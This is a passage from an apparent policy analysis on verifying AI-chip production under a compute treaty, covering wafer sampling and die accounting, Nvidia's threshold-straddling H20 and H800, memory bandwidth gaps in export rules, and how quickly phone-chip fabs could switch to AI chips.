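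Under BIS's rules, foundries had to place each chip on the correct side of a numerical threshold, often from a bare die and the customer's description. A treaty would need that precision only for chips near its threshold. An inspector with a few samples could quickly classify the others, and the 910B would not have been difficult to recognize, given its die's size and rows of AI cores.

### When the state is doing the deceiving

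Sophgo's order deceived TSMC even though the foundry had strong reasons to want the truth, including the risk of a billion-dollar fine. TSMC told two governments once it knew, and those governments also wanted to find the dies. Under a treaty, by contrast, the government filing the declaration might be hiding the dies itself.

A state could disguise AI chips as other products without the fab's help. A ministry could set up a design company, order dies that it describes as car processors, and send them to a military plant for packaging. The foundry would be in TSMC's position, except that inspectors could open its files and follow the dies to the packager. Huawei sold its processors, so a laboratory could get one and take it apart. Chips that go straight from a military plant into a closed data center may never reach such a laboratory, so the evidence would have to come from the fab, before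 the dies leave.

Verification would be much harder if the fab took part in the deception. Process node and transistor count, the two facts BIS prefers, can be verified because the foundry and the packager know them. If both companies are lying, their statements, test records and design files are of very little use, and inspectors can rely only on wafers they choose themselves.

Random sampling is much more likely to catch a large diversion than a small one. In the two-layer example, up to 12,600 of the 5 nm wafers might have held phone processors, which would fill 504 boxes at 25 wafers to a box. If 40 of those boxes secretly held AI wafers, enough for about 50,000 AI processors, an inspector who opened 30 boxes at random would have a better than 90% chance of finding at least one of them. If only four boxes held AI wafers, enough for 5,000 processors, the chance would fall to about 22%.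 If the state diverted four boxes every month, monthly checks would have about a 95% chance of catching it within a year, but by then it could have 60,000 processors.

These odds assume that the inspector sees every box. With a day's notice, an operator could move some boxes to another building, but it could not finish the wafers in them, because an advanced wafer spends roughly three months in the fab. Visits every two months would find most hidden wafers still in process, if the inspectors could choose when to come and could trace each box through the fab's tracking system.

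Whistleblowers could help here, as they could with a secret fab, but Wasil and colleagues warn that a determined state might block employees from contacting the verifying authority, and they suggest regular in-person interviews. Engineers who set up a process for an undeclared product would know about it, as would the people who test the dies. Interviews would work less well where employees fear their own government.

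In the November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion of US export controls and may respond with import restrictions or new licence requirements. Such threats are weaker between the United States and China, since each can retaliate.

### Matching wafers with dies

Sampling shows what is on the wafers. To find out whether any dies are missing, inspectors could keep accounts, as nuclear inspectors do for uranium. The accounts would have to show every wafer that entered the line as finished, scrapped or still inside, and every die on a finished wafer as shipped, in stock or rejected.

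The fab in the two-layer example declared 200,000 AI processors of 800 mm². Suppose it started 4,100 wafers for them three months earlier, scrapped 100 during processing and finished 4,000. Each wafer holds 64 dies, so the fab must account for 256,000 dies. The table compares an honest fab, where 50 dies on each wafer work, with one where 55 work and the operator keeps the extra five.

| | Honest fab | Fab that hides good dies |
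|---|---|---|
| Wafers finished | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Dies on those wafers | 256,000 | 256,000 |
| Good dies made | 200,000 | 220,000 |
| Good dies declared | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Rejects declared | 56,000 | 56,000 |
| Rejects actually in the scrap | 56,000 | 36,000 |

The two fabs file the same figures and both accounts balance, but the second fab has hidden 20,000 processors. That is enough for 1,250 of the 16-chip clusters that the draft by Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored. A fab that wants to cheat may be tempted to understate its yield because outsiders can only estimate it. SemiAnalysis calculates that small improvements beyond its forecast would let SMIC make several million Ascend dies from a smaller share of its capacity.

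Weighing the scrap would reveal the difference. At full wafer thickness an 800 mm² die weighs about 1.4 grams, so 56,000 rejects should weigh about 81 kilograms, and the second fab's scrap would be 29 kilograms short. The operator could make up the weight with other silicon, so inspectors would also have to look at some of the rejects and watch their destruction. Destroying the rejects also matters because a die that fails the test for a commercial product may still be good enough for a state that badly wants computing power. Nvidia sells the H100 with 132 of its 144 computing blocks switched on, which lets it use dies with a few faults.

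The account would have to cover wafers that never become products, such as those the fab runs to test its own processes and those on which several customers share space for prototypes. It would also have to cover wafers still in production. The 5 nm line starts 18,000 wafers a month and each takes three months to process, so the line holds about 54,000 at any time. An inspector would need a count of them at the start and end of each period.

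The Semiconductor Industry Association asked BIS to exempt both kinds, and suggested a limit of 600 bare dies or 10 wafers per customer for each shared run. It argued that such small numbers could not support AI applications. But under a treaty that limited clusters to 16 chips, 600 dies as powerful as the H100 would fill 37 clusters, so prototypes and test wafers would need to be listed separately in the account.

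## Chips designed to fall below the line

Even perfect accounting of wafers and dies would cover only the chips that a treaty requires fabs to report. A designer can keep a chip out of it without lying, by making the chip slightly slower than the threshold. Nvidia has designed chips for the Chinese market this way since 2022, and these chips show how much computing power can stay below a threshold even when everyone follows the rules.

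### The A800, H800 and H20

The October 2022 limits covered a chip only if it exceeded the thresholds for both arithmetic performance and links to other chips. According to *China's AI Chip Deficit* (McGuire, 2025), an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, they were meant to stop sales to China of Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, and anything as capable. Nvidia kept the A100's arithmetic performance, slowed its links from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second (GB/s), and sold the result in China as the A800. In March 2023 it announced the H800, which had the same arithmetic performance as the H100 but slower links. Allen described it in testimony to a House committee as a "degraded version" of the H100.

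The October 2023 rule dropped the link test, and Fierce Electronics reported that sales of both chips to China would have to stop. On November 9, about three weeks after BIS announced the rule, the research firm SemiAnalysis revealed that Nvidia already had samples of three replacements, the most powerful of which was the H20. The firm's article, *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023), described Nvidia as "perfectly straddling the line" on performance and density.

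| Chip | TPP | Density | Memory bandwidth | Link speed | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 2,000 GB/s | 600 GB/s | Restricted from October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 2,000 GB/s | 400 GB/s | Unrestricted until October 2023 |
| H100 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 3,350 GB/s | 900 GB/s | Restricted from October 2022 |
| H800 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 3,350 GB/s | 400 GB/s | Unrestricted until October 2023 |
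| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4,000 GB/s | 900 GB/s | Unrestricted until April 2025 |

The H20 performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it 15% of the H100's TPP on a die of the same size. It falls just below two limits of the milder class, 3A090.b. One is a TPP of 2,400 for chips with a density of at least 1.6, and the H20 is 1.3% below it. The other is a density of 3.2 for chips with a TPP of at least 1,600, and the H20 is 9% below it. If the H20 had reached either limit, Nvidia would have had to notify BIS before selling it to China, as with the fastest gaming cards.

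Nvidia got the H20 below the line by switching off part of the chip. Architects' Tech Alliance's *Analysis of Nvidia’s China‑Specific Cut‑Down GPUs* says that the H20 has 41% fewer cores than the H100. Losing those cores would only reduce performance to about 580 trillion operations a second, so each remaining core must also do only about a quarter of the work it did in the H100. CSET notes that companies often reduce a chip's performance during testing and packaging, after the die has left the fab. A treaty could therefore apply its line to what a die can do before the cut, which would probably count the H20. But this would also overstate the output of honest fabs, since makers switch off faulty parts of many dies so that they can sell them.

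### What Chinese companies did with them

The Chinese company DeepSeek says it trained its V3 model in less than two months on 2,048 H800s, whose chip-to-chip links are less than half as fast as the H100's. The model still alarmed American policymakers.

The evidence on the H20 is less direct. *The H20 Problem*, by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that wanted H20 sales stopped, argues that Tencent probably used H20s to train Hunyuan-Large, a model that took about 3.5 × 10^24 operations. Tencent's published code mentions the H20, but only in instructions for fine-tuning, the adjustment of a model after its main training. The institute calculates that a cluster of about 2,700 H20s, just small enough to escape the American definition of a supercomputer, would have needed four to nine months to train the model. At 40% of its peak speed, that cluster would pass 10^24 operations,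 the point at which the draft by Scher and colleagues bans a training run, in about ten weeks.

Nvidia made at least a million H20s in 2024, with a combined TPP of about 2.4 billion, equal to that of 150,000 H100s. Under an output trigger copied from 3A090, TSMC's plants would have been on the list because they also made H100s, but the count would have omitted every H20.

Early in 2025 ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered another $16 billion worth of H20s, or about 1.3 million chips. In April the US government told Nvidia that exporting them broke the rules on supercomputers in China. Those rules depend on what a buyer does with a chip, so officials could stop H20 exports without changing the performance threshold. A production declaration can't depend on use in this way, because the fab reports a chip before anyone has used it.

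### Why a slower chip can run a model faster

Patel and colleagues estimated that the H20 would be over 20% faster than the H100 at running large language models. The difference comes from memory, because a language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and for each token the chip has to read the model's weights (the numbers set in training) from its memory.

Suppose a model has 70 billion weights of 8 bits each, which take up 70 gigabytes. The chip reads all of them for every token and performs two operations per weight, or 140 billion operations.

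| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth | 3,350 GB/s | 4,000 GB/s |
| Complete reads of the model per second | 48 | 57 |
| Tokens per second that its arithmetic allows | 14,100 | 2,100 |
| Users it can serve at once before arithmetic becomes the limit | About 295 | About 37 |

With one user, the H100 produces at most 48 tokens a second and the H20 at most 57. The H20 is 19% faster, close to the published estimate. Both chips leave nearly all their arithmetic capacity idle. A chip can serve several users with one read of the weights, so arithmetic matters more as the number of users grows. Past 295 users, the H100 is almost seven times as fast. Real systems also have to read data about each user's conversation, so memory remains the limit up to a larger number of users. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* likewise finds that the H20 has the advantage in response time at low batch sizes, when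 few users share a chip.

TPP omits all of this because BIS designed it when officials worried mainly about training. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (Institute for Progress, 2025) treats processing speed as the usual limit on training and memory bandwidth as the usual limit on running models, though McGuire thinks training needs both. The institute's stronger point is that developers now run models as part of making them, to generate training data and to teach them by trial and error. A treaty that limits AI development therefore can't treat running models as a separate commercial matter.

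TPP leaves out memory bandwidth, which badly distorts comparisons between chips. The draft by Scher and colleagues would allow 16 H100s outside monitored sites. By TPP, 107 H20s equal those 16 H100s, but by memory bandwidth they equal 128 H100s. Nvidia's H200 has the same processor die as the H100 and therefore the same TPP, but it has more memory and reads it 43% faster.

TPP also doesn't reflect which number formats a chip supports. McGuire notes that Huawei's best chips can't do arithmetic in 8-bit floating point, a low-precision format that developers use to speed up their work. *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell* lists the Ascend 910C's TPP as 12,032, which is 76% of the H200's. In 8-bit floating-point work, however, the 910C performs 752 trillion operations a second, 38% of the H200's 1,979 trillion.

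### The limits of January 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added memory bandwidth to its tests when it opened sales of the H200 to China, a change President Trump had announced in December 2025. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) makes a chip eligible for the easier review if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total DRAM bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s. The H200 is below both limits, with a TPP of 15,824 and a bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s.

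Total DRAM bandwidth is the combined speed at which a chip exchanges data with its memory chips, whether HBM in the same package or ordinary graphics memory outside it. The maker must include any memory traffic it doesn't count as link speed, so a designer can't hide bandwidth by moving the memory further away. The definition doesn't cover memory built into the processor. Groq's first chip reads its built-in memory at up to 80,000 GB/s and has a DRAM bandwidth of zero, but its TPP of about 6,000 would still put it above the main 3A090 line.

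BIS also requires an independent laboratory in the United States to test samples from every shipment and confirm the TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and link speed. Treaty inspectors could run the same tests, but only on finished chips, so the packager would have to report the memory bandwidth.

The limits are a poor model for a treaty because they are drawn around two existing products. That suits a government that wants to permit those products, but a treaty needs limits based on what the parties fear. BIS named AMD's MI325X as the other chip it had in mind, and its TPP of about 20,900 is within 1% of the limit. A matching 25% tariff fits the products even more tightly. According to Pillsbury (2026), a law firm, it applies to chips with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 or between 20,800 and 21,100, each with its own narrow range of memory bandwidth, so it would not apply to a chip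 with a TPP of 19,000.

If a treaty required a declaration for any chip above either a TPP line or a memory bandwidth line, a designer would have to keep a chip under both lines to avoid declaring it. A memory bandwidth line at 2,000 GB/s would cover the H20 but not the RTX 4090, whose memory runs at about 1,000 GB/s. The January rule left the 3A090 entry unchanged, so a treaty that copied the entry would not include a memory bandwidth line.

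### Two more ways under the line

Nvidia's H20 is only one of the designs that 3A090 allows. The lowest TPP threshold in the entry is 1,600, so a chip at 1,599 falls outside it at any performance density. A chip with a performance density below 1.6 can have a TPP of up to 4,799 and still fall outside it. The table shows what each design would need to match one H100 in TPP.

| Design | TPP | Density | Silicon per chip | Chips needed | Total silicon |
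|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 814 mm² | 1 | 814 mm² |
| Small and dense | 1,599 | 19.4 | 82 mm² | 10 | About 820 mm² |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 814 mm² | 7 | About 5,700 mm² |
| Large and sparse | 4,799 | Just under 1.6 | 3,000 mm² | 3.3 | 9,900 mm² |

The small, dense chip uses more of each wafer than a die the size of the H100's, because small rectangles leave less unused space at the edge. A wafer holds about 785 of the small chips, compared with 63 of the large dies, which gives about 25% more TPP per wafer. A flaw also ruins a much smaller piece of silicon.

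Ten smaller chips are a poor substitute for one H100 when they have to work together. BIS counts chips on the same circuit board together, so each would need its own board, and data that an H100 moves across a single piece of silicon would have to travel through cables. Even an H100 receives data from other chips at 450 GB/s at most, about an eighth of the rate from its own memory. If the ten chips spent a fifth of their time waiting for each other, the owner would need 13 to match one H100. If they spent half their time waiting, the owner would need 20. Each chip would also need its own memory. Even with one HBM stack per chip, ten chips would need twice as many stacks as an H100, and HBM is scarce in China. Epoch AI expects that Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if it had to rely on Chinese HBM.

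Huawei has shown that linking weaker chips can work. Its CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend 910C processors. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* puts its peak at 300 petaflops, or 300,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Nvidia's rack of 72 Blackwell chips reaches 180 petaflops, according to The Next Platform's *The Separate But Equal AI Realms Of China And The US*. Huawei uses about five times as many chips, each about a third as fast. The Next Platform expects Huawei's machine to use far more electricity but thinks the full cost might not be very different. However, peak figures overstate how well Huawei's chips perform relative to Nvidia's. DeepSeek's researchers found that a 910C does 60% of the work of an H100, although its TPP is 76% as high. Using ten chips in place of each H100 would be harder to manage than using five in place of each Blackwell, but a government with plenty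 of power stations and few other options might accept that.

The large, sparse design is much less attractive because it needs 12 times as much silicon as an H100 to reach the same TPP. A designer could recover some of the loss by filling the extra area with built-in memory, which counts as die area and also helps run models.

### Whether the line can be repaired

Supporters of a performance line can reply that a density threshold forces chipmakers to give up much of their computing power to evade it. For the H20 this is largely true. The 5 nm line in the two-layer example could make 900,000 H100-class processors a month, but the same number of H20s would have the TPP of only 135,000 H100s. McGuire's forecast for Huawei also shows how hard it is to make up for weaker chips by producing more of them. Even if Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027,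 it would produce about 5% of Nvidia's computing power in 2025 and 2% in 2027.

But this loss is in arithmetic performance, and the H20 lost no memory bandwidth. Chips with a TPP below 1,600 are also exempt from every test, whatever their density. The parties could remove that floor and use a density threshold of 5.92 alone, but this would cover ordinary gaming cards such as Nvidia's RTX 4060, which has a TPP of about 970 and a density of 6.1.

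Adding up the performance of all the chips a fab makes works better than a per-chip threshold. Ten chips at 1,599 TPP would then count for slightly more than one H100, and a designer would gain nothing by splitting a product into smaller chips. American rules use totals for chip sales as well as remote access. Under the January rule, the total TPP of a product sold to China may not exceed half of what its maker has shipped to American customers. The Institute for Progress notes more generally that a single chip's performance matters less once a buyer can join many chips in a cluster.

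The total needs a performance floor for each chip, because phone chips would otherwise dominate it. If 100 million of Apple's chips from Phoenix each matched the A16, they would add up to between 860,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents, though they would be impractical for training a model. A floor of 800 TPP would exclude the A16, whose TPP is at most a few hundred, and anyone using chips below the floor would have to link at least 20 to match the TPP of one H100. The parties would have to raise the floor as phone processors improve. They would also need a second total for memory bandwidth, since a million H20s count as 150,000 H100s by TPP and as 1.2 million by bandwidth.

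A treaty can best avoid this problem by setting its line much lower than an export rule does. BIS has to leave room for trade, because every chip above its line may be a lost sale. Nvidia's H20 orders were worth $16 billion, which was reason enough to redesign a product. A company loses no customers when its chip is declared, so it has little reason to spend money on a slower version. The parties could therefore require declarations for every chip with a TPP of at least 800 or memory bandwidth of at least 2,000 GB/s. That would cover the H20 and both of the other designs in the table, but it would also include gaming cards and some computers for self-driving cars.

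A lower line works only while declaring chips remains a small burden. If the treaty also caps production, each declared chip uses up part of a state's allowance, and designing a chip with a TPP of 799 to avoid declaring it becomes worthwhile. A lower line also loses some of the narrow reach that made an output trigger attractive. At a TPP of 800, a fab with a 7 nm or finer process would stay off the list only if it made nothing but slow chips, such as phone processors and simple car controllers, so few fabs beyond those making phone chips would be exempt.

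## How fast other production could switch to AI chips

Phone-chip fabs are the main group that even a low performance threshold would exempt. The exemption does little harm if these fabs need years to start making AI processors, because the other parties would have time to notice and respond, but it does much more harm if they need only months. That time depends mainly on whether someone has already designed an AI chip for the fab's process. The number of usable chips also depends on memory and packaging.

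### What the advanced lines make now

TSMC reports its revenue by process and by type of product, but not by both together, so outsiders have to estimate AI's share of each process. The best figures are for 3 nm. The SemiAnalysis forecast mentioned earlier, in which AI takes most of TSMC's 3 nm wafers, comes from *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026). It includes the general-purpose processors and network chips in AI servers, so AI processors alone take a smaller share. Phone processors use 437,000 of the 3 nm wafers TSMC starts in 2026, or about 36,000 a month, which is nearly twice the capacity of the phone fab in the earlier example.

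| Process | Share going to AI | Other products |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC 3 nm | Just under 60% in 2026, 86% forecast for 2027 | Phone processors for Apple, Qualcomm and MediaTek, and PC processors for Apple and Intel |
| TSMC 5/4 nm | Not published, but includes Nvidia's Blackwell and AMD's MI300 | Phone processors such as Apple's A16 |
| TSMC 7 nm | Not published | Older processors, game console chips and wireless chips |
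| SMIC 7 nm class | Fairly low in 2025, according to SemiAnalysis | Huawei's Kirin phone processors |

According to TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), processes at 7 nm and below earned 77% of wafer revenue, including 11 points from 7 nm, while high-performance computing earned 66% of all revenue. If the two percentages had the same base, high-performance computing would account for roughly 56% to 86% of revenue from these advanced processes combined, and AI alone for less.

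SemiAnalysis reports that phones fell from 46% of TSMC's revenue in 2020 to 29% in 2025. Some of that change came from new capacity, so it doesn't prove that TSMC moved phone lines to AI. But TSMC says it shares capacity flexibly among its 7, 5 and 3 nm processes, and *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that Amazon's chip unit got more 3 nm capacity as TSMC adjusted its allocations in the third quarter of 2026.

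Chiam and colleagues expect weaker phone sales to free more wafers. If TSMC moved a quarter of its 3 nm phone wafers to AI, it could make about 700,000 more Rubins, Nvidia's newest AI processors, provided memory and packaging kept up. Epoch AI puts a Rubin at 35,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, so its TPP is almost nine times an H100's. The extra Rubins would add about 6.2 million H100-equivalents, more than a quarter of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2026.

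The spare capacity is also moving to a newer process, as phone makers plan to leave 3 nm for 2 nm. SemiAnalysis expects Apple to take 48% of 2 nm wafers. A 2 nm fab that made only phone processors would not have to declare anything under an output trigger, even though it would have the most advanced lines in the world.

### The certification in the January 2026 rule

American export rules already guard against AI chips for one customer displacing chips for another. When the Bureau of Industry and Security opened sales of the H200 to China in January 2026, it required exporters to certify that the sales would not delay any American orders for advanced-node chips. Exporters must also certify, with supporting data, that making chips for China will not divert foundry capacity from making chips on a similar or more advanced process for users in the United States.

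An exporter is badly placed to promise that its chips for China won't take foundry capacity from American customers. Nvidia knows its own orders, but not what Apple or AMD would have ordered if TSMC had offered them the same wafers. TSMC makes the H200 on a 5 nm-class process, and it is converting 5 nm tools to 3 nm because 3 nm capacity is short. A wafer for a Chinese H200 may therefore take up tools that could have served American customers on either process. BIS says it will routinely confirm relevant parts of the certifications by any methods it thinks appropriate, but the rule doesn't require the foundry to report anything.

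The public record doesn't show whether the certification works. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reported in 2026 that Nvidia had shipped no H200s to China under the new licences, because Washington and Beijing had set contradictory conditions. Chiam and colleagues note that Nvidia had turned to Amkor to package H200s for China. Those chips would not use TSMC's packaging lines, but they would still use its wafers.

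A capacity declaration would let officials check such a promise. If TSMC declared its wafer starts on each process and how many went to AI chips, officials could see whether other production shrank as exports grew. An output declaration would show only the growth in AI chips, which could equally have come from a new line.

### The steps of a switch

Engineers design a chip for one manufacturing process, using its spacing rules and its library of ready-made circuits. A chip designed for TSMC's 4 nm process can't be made on a Samsung line, or on TSMC's own 3 nm line, until engineers redo much of the layout. A new AI processor usually takes between 18 months and three years to design.

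The fab then needs masks, the patterned plates that lithography machines use to print each layer. An advanced chip needs dozens, and making a set takes a month or two. A second fab making the same chip needs its own set.

The operator then runs trial wafers. Each pass through the line takes about three months, so the operator learns slowly from its mistakes, and any that remain reduce yield most on the large dies used in AI chips. Epoch AI calculates that a process that yields 70% on a 137 mm² phone die would yield only 12% on an 800 mm² die. A line that makes phone chips profitably may therefore produce mostly defective AI chips at first.

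Volume production takes another three months. The operator can't convert the phone wafers already in the line, because the phone chip's transistors are built in the earliest layers. A fab that starts 20,000 phone wafers a month would keep finishing them for three months after the last one started.

HBM can delay finished AI chips even when the processor dies are ready. Epoch AI assumes five months from the start of a memory wafer to a finished AI chip, although a state with a stock of HBM could skip most of that wait. Packaging and testing take one or two months.

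The table adds up these times for three fabs. The figures for design, masks and trial wafers are rough, and vary with the chip.

| Step | Fab that already makes the AI chip | Phone fab, design ready for its process | Phone fab, no AI design for its process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | None | None | 18 to 36 months |
| Masks | None | 1 to 2 months | 1 to 2 months |
| Trial wafers and tuning | None | 3 to 4 months | 6 to 9 months |
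| Volume wafers in the fab | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| HBM, made in parallel | Up to 5 months | Up to 5 months | Up to 5 months |
| Packaging and test | 1 to 2 months | 1 to 2 months | 1 to 2 months |
| Time to the first large batch | 4 to 5 months | 8 to 11 months | About 2.5 to 4 years |

A state in a hurry could start volume wafers before the trial results arrive, which would cut the middle case to five to seven months but risk scrapping many wafers. The times also depend on the foundry. Tom's Hardware cites JP Morgan's estimate that SMIC needs about eight months from starting a wafer to finishing a packaged Ascend chip, while TSMC needs about three for similar processes.

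Building a new fab takes much longer than switching an existing line. In October 2026 TSMC announced another 3 nm fab in Tainan that will reach volume production in the first half of 2028, according to 张 in *台积电法说会*. A state that wanted many more AI chips within a year would therefore have to convert existing capacity. The quickest to convert would be a line making phone chips on a process for which an AI chip design already exists, such as TSMC's 5/4 nm lines today.

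These times also determine how much warning each declaration would give. Suppose the middle fab switches openly and reports every month. If it reports finished AI dies, it first appears on the list only a month or two before the first chips are ready to use. If it reports wafers started for AI chips, it appears about three months earlier. A state that hid the switch would report neither. But if a capability trigger had already put the fab on the list, inspectors could sample the AI wafers during their three months in the production line.

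### A breakout worked through

Suppose the phone fab from the earlier example switches its whole 5 nm line to a chip like the H100. It starts 20,000 wafers a month, each with room for 63 dies of 814 mm², and 70% of the dies work. That gives about 44 good dies per wafer. With one die per H100, the line could support 882,000 H100-equivalents a month, or 10.6 million a year. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make about 23 million in 2026.

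An H100 also needs 80 gigabytes of HBM. Figures from Chiam and colleagues imply world HBM demand of about 35 billion gigabits in 2026, or 365 million gigabytes a month, and supply is unlikely to exceed demand in a shortage. The phone fab's dies would need 71 million gigabytes a month, about a fifth of the world's HBM.

Packaging capacity is harder to estimate because TSMC doesn't publish it. Borecraft's *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one* (2026), an article on a small hardware blog, forecasts that one TSMC packaging site will process 40,000 wafers a month by late 2026 using CoWoS, TSMC's main packaging method for AI chips. If 29 H100-sized packages fit on a packaging wafer, the phone fab's dies would need about 30,000 of these wafers a month, three-quarters of the site's forecast output.

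The result is therefore the smallest of three numbers, and it depends heavily on what the state can obtain. The shares in the middle row of the table are arbitrary.

| What the state can obtain | HBM allows | Packaging allows | Finished H100-equivalents a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the world's HBM and three-quarters of the packaging site | 882,000 | 882,000 | 882,000 |
| 5% of the world's HBM and a tenth of the packaging site | 228,000 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
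| The Chinese-made HBM that Epoch AI expects Huawei to get in 2026, with ample packaging | 24,000 | 882,000 | 24,000 |

With only Chinese HBM, fewer than 600 of the 20,000 wafers would end up in finished chips. That would still be 24,000 chips a month, enough for 1,500 of the 16-chip clusters in the draft by Scher and colleagues.

The estimate in the top row is probably too high. Chiam and colleagues' estimate for Rubin is about six finished processors for each 3 nm wafer taken from phones. A Rubin has two large processor dies, so the assumptions used here would give 22. Part of the gap may come from the other 3 nm chips a Rubin system needs, such as general-purpose processors and network switches, and part from lower yields. A real breakout might produce only a third of the calculated number of chips, though each would be much faster than an H100.

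The speed of switching also depends on which input is scarce. In March 2026 Chiam and colleagues thought that wafers were the main limit on AI chips and that the packaging shortage was easing. In June Borecraft called packaging the tighter constraint, and in September Chen described 3 nm, 2 nm and CoWoS packaging as all in short supply. Where wafers are the limit, as they seem to be for TSMC's customers, wafers freed from phone production can be used for AI chips fairly directly. Where HBM is the limit, switching more wafers only produces more unfinished dies.

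A stockpile of processor dies without memory still has some value, because the dies can be stored. Huawei relied for two years on the TSMC dies it got through Sophgo's orders. A state could switch its phone-chip lines to AI processors early, store the dies and package them as memory arrived, so a shortage of HBM would delay the breakout but not prevent it.

### China's shared 7 nm lines

SMIC makes Huawei's Kirin phone processors and Ascend AI processors with the same family of 7 nm-class processes. It uses the newest of these, N+3, for the Ascend 950PR. SemiAnalysis found that SMIC also makes the Kirin 9030, a recent phone processor. Because the AI designs and masks already exist, SMIC matches the first fab in the table of times, except that its production is slower.

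In September 2025 SemiAnalysis wrote that SMIC used only a fairly small part of its capacity for Ascend because small phone dies made better business sense, and that "this can change quickly". It expected SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below to reach 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026. It estimated that Huawei could have tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if SMIC made nothing else.

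Estimates of Huawei's output differ widely. Jeffrey Kessler, an under secretary at the Commerce Department, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would be able to make just 200,000 Ascends that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). In a letter to the department, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) described the figure as a projection of what Huawei could manufacture indigenously, so it presumably leaves out chips built around TSMC's dies. SemiAnalysis, which included those chips, estimated 805,000 and called the 200,000 figure significantly off the mark.

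IEEE ComSoc Techblog's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* cites a Bloomberg report based on people familiar with Huawei's plans. They expected about 600,000 910C chips in 2026, roughly double the 2025 figure, and up to 1.6 million dies across the whole Ascend line. Feith (2026), testifying to the Senate Banking Committee, cited an Institute for Progress forecast measured in Nvidia B300s, a faster successor to the H100. If each B300 counts as about 3.4 H100s, based on 4-bit speed, the forecast range is 210,000 to 550,000 H100-equivalents.

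| Source | Year | Estimate | Method or scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department, in Bloomberg Law | 2025 | 200,000 chips | Chips made in China, method unpublished |
| Bloomberg, in IEEE ComSoc Techblog | 2025 | About 300,000 chips | 910C only, from people who know the plans |
| SemiAnalysis | 2025 | 805,000 chips | Wafers, yield and HBM, including TSMC's dies |
| SemiAnalysis | 2026 | 250,000 to 300,000 chips | Chinese HBM only, forecast in September 2025 |
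| Bloomberg, in IEEE ComSoc Techblog | 2026 | About 600,000 chips | 910C only, from people who know the plans |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 1.5 million chips, or 880,000 H100-equivalents | Adds up each source of memory |
| Institute for Progress, in Feith | 2026 | 210,000 to 550,000 H100-equivalents | Converted from B300-equivalents |

The estimates disagree partly because a figure for "Ascend chips" may refer to dies or to finished processors, and each 910C uses two dies. Estimates based on wafers also tend to be higher than those based on memory. Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%* describes a bank forecast, taken from a snippet on social media, of 7,000 SMIC wafers a month in 2025 and a yield of 30% by the end of the year. At 80 dies per wafer, a full year at that yield would give 2 million dies, enough for a million 910Cs. SemiAnalysis expected SMIC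 to make enough dies in 2025 for about 1.5 million Ascends, many of which Huawei could not finish for lack of HBM.

SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI agree that HBM is the bottleneck. SemiAnalysis calculated that with enough HBM, its forecast of 300,000 910Cs for 2026 would rise to more than 5 million. Epoch AI's total for 2026 is higher because it includes chips that use other memory. Only 240,000 of its 1.5 million chips use Chinese-made HBM. Another 430,000 use foreign HBM that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled in by 2025, 80,000 use newly smuggled HBM, and 750,000 use slower memory similar to the kind in phones. Epoch AI calls its estimate of smuggling highly speculative.

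A declaration would have settled some of these disputes, but the two kinds would have settled different ones:

| Question | Output declaration by fabs | Capacity declaration by fabs |
|---|---|---|
| How many Ascend dies did SMIC make in 2025? | Yes | Only an upper limit |
| How many finished Ascends did Huawei get? | Only if packaging plants also reported | No |
| How many wafers can SMIC start at 7 nm and below? | No | Yes |
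| How many Ascends could SMIC make if it stopped making phone chips? | No | Roughly, with an assumed yield |
| How many TSMC dies and foreign HBM stacks did Huawei hold? | No | No |

An honest count of output would have shown whether the Commerce Department or SemiAnalysis was closer on production in China. But a count of 200,000 chips would not show whether SMIC could multiply that output, which is what matters for breakout. Estimates of capacity also conflict. Tom's Hardware gives 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month in 2025 for everything at 22 nm and below, while SemiAnalysis gives about the same number for 7 nm and below alone. Tom's Hardware also reports that SMIC wants 100,000 wafers a month at 7 and 5 nm within two years, and that Huawei is adding two dedicated fabs whose ownership is unclear. If those fabs started with phone chips, a rule triggered by AI chip output would leave them off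 the list.

Huawei's chips are only part of China's total. Cambricon, another Chinese designer, aims to deliver about 500,000 AI chips in 2026, more than triple its 2025 output, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. Like Huawei, it depends on SMIC's yields and on scarce HBM.

### Declaring memory and packaging instead

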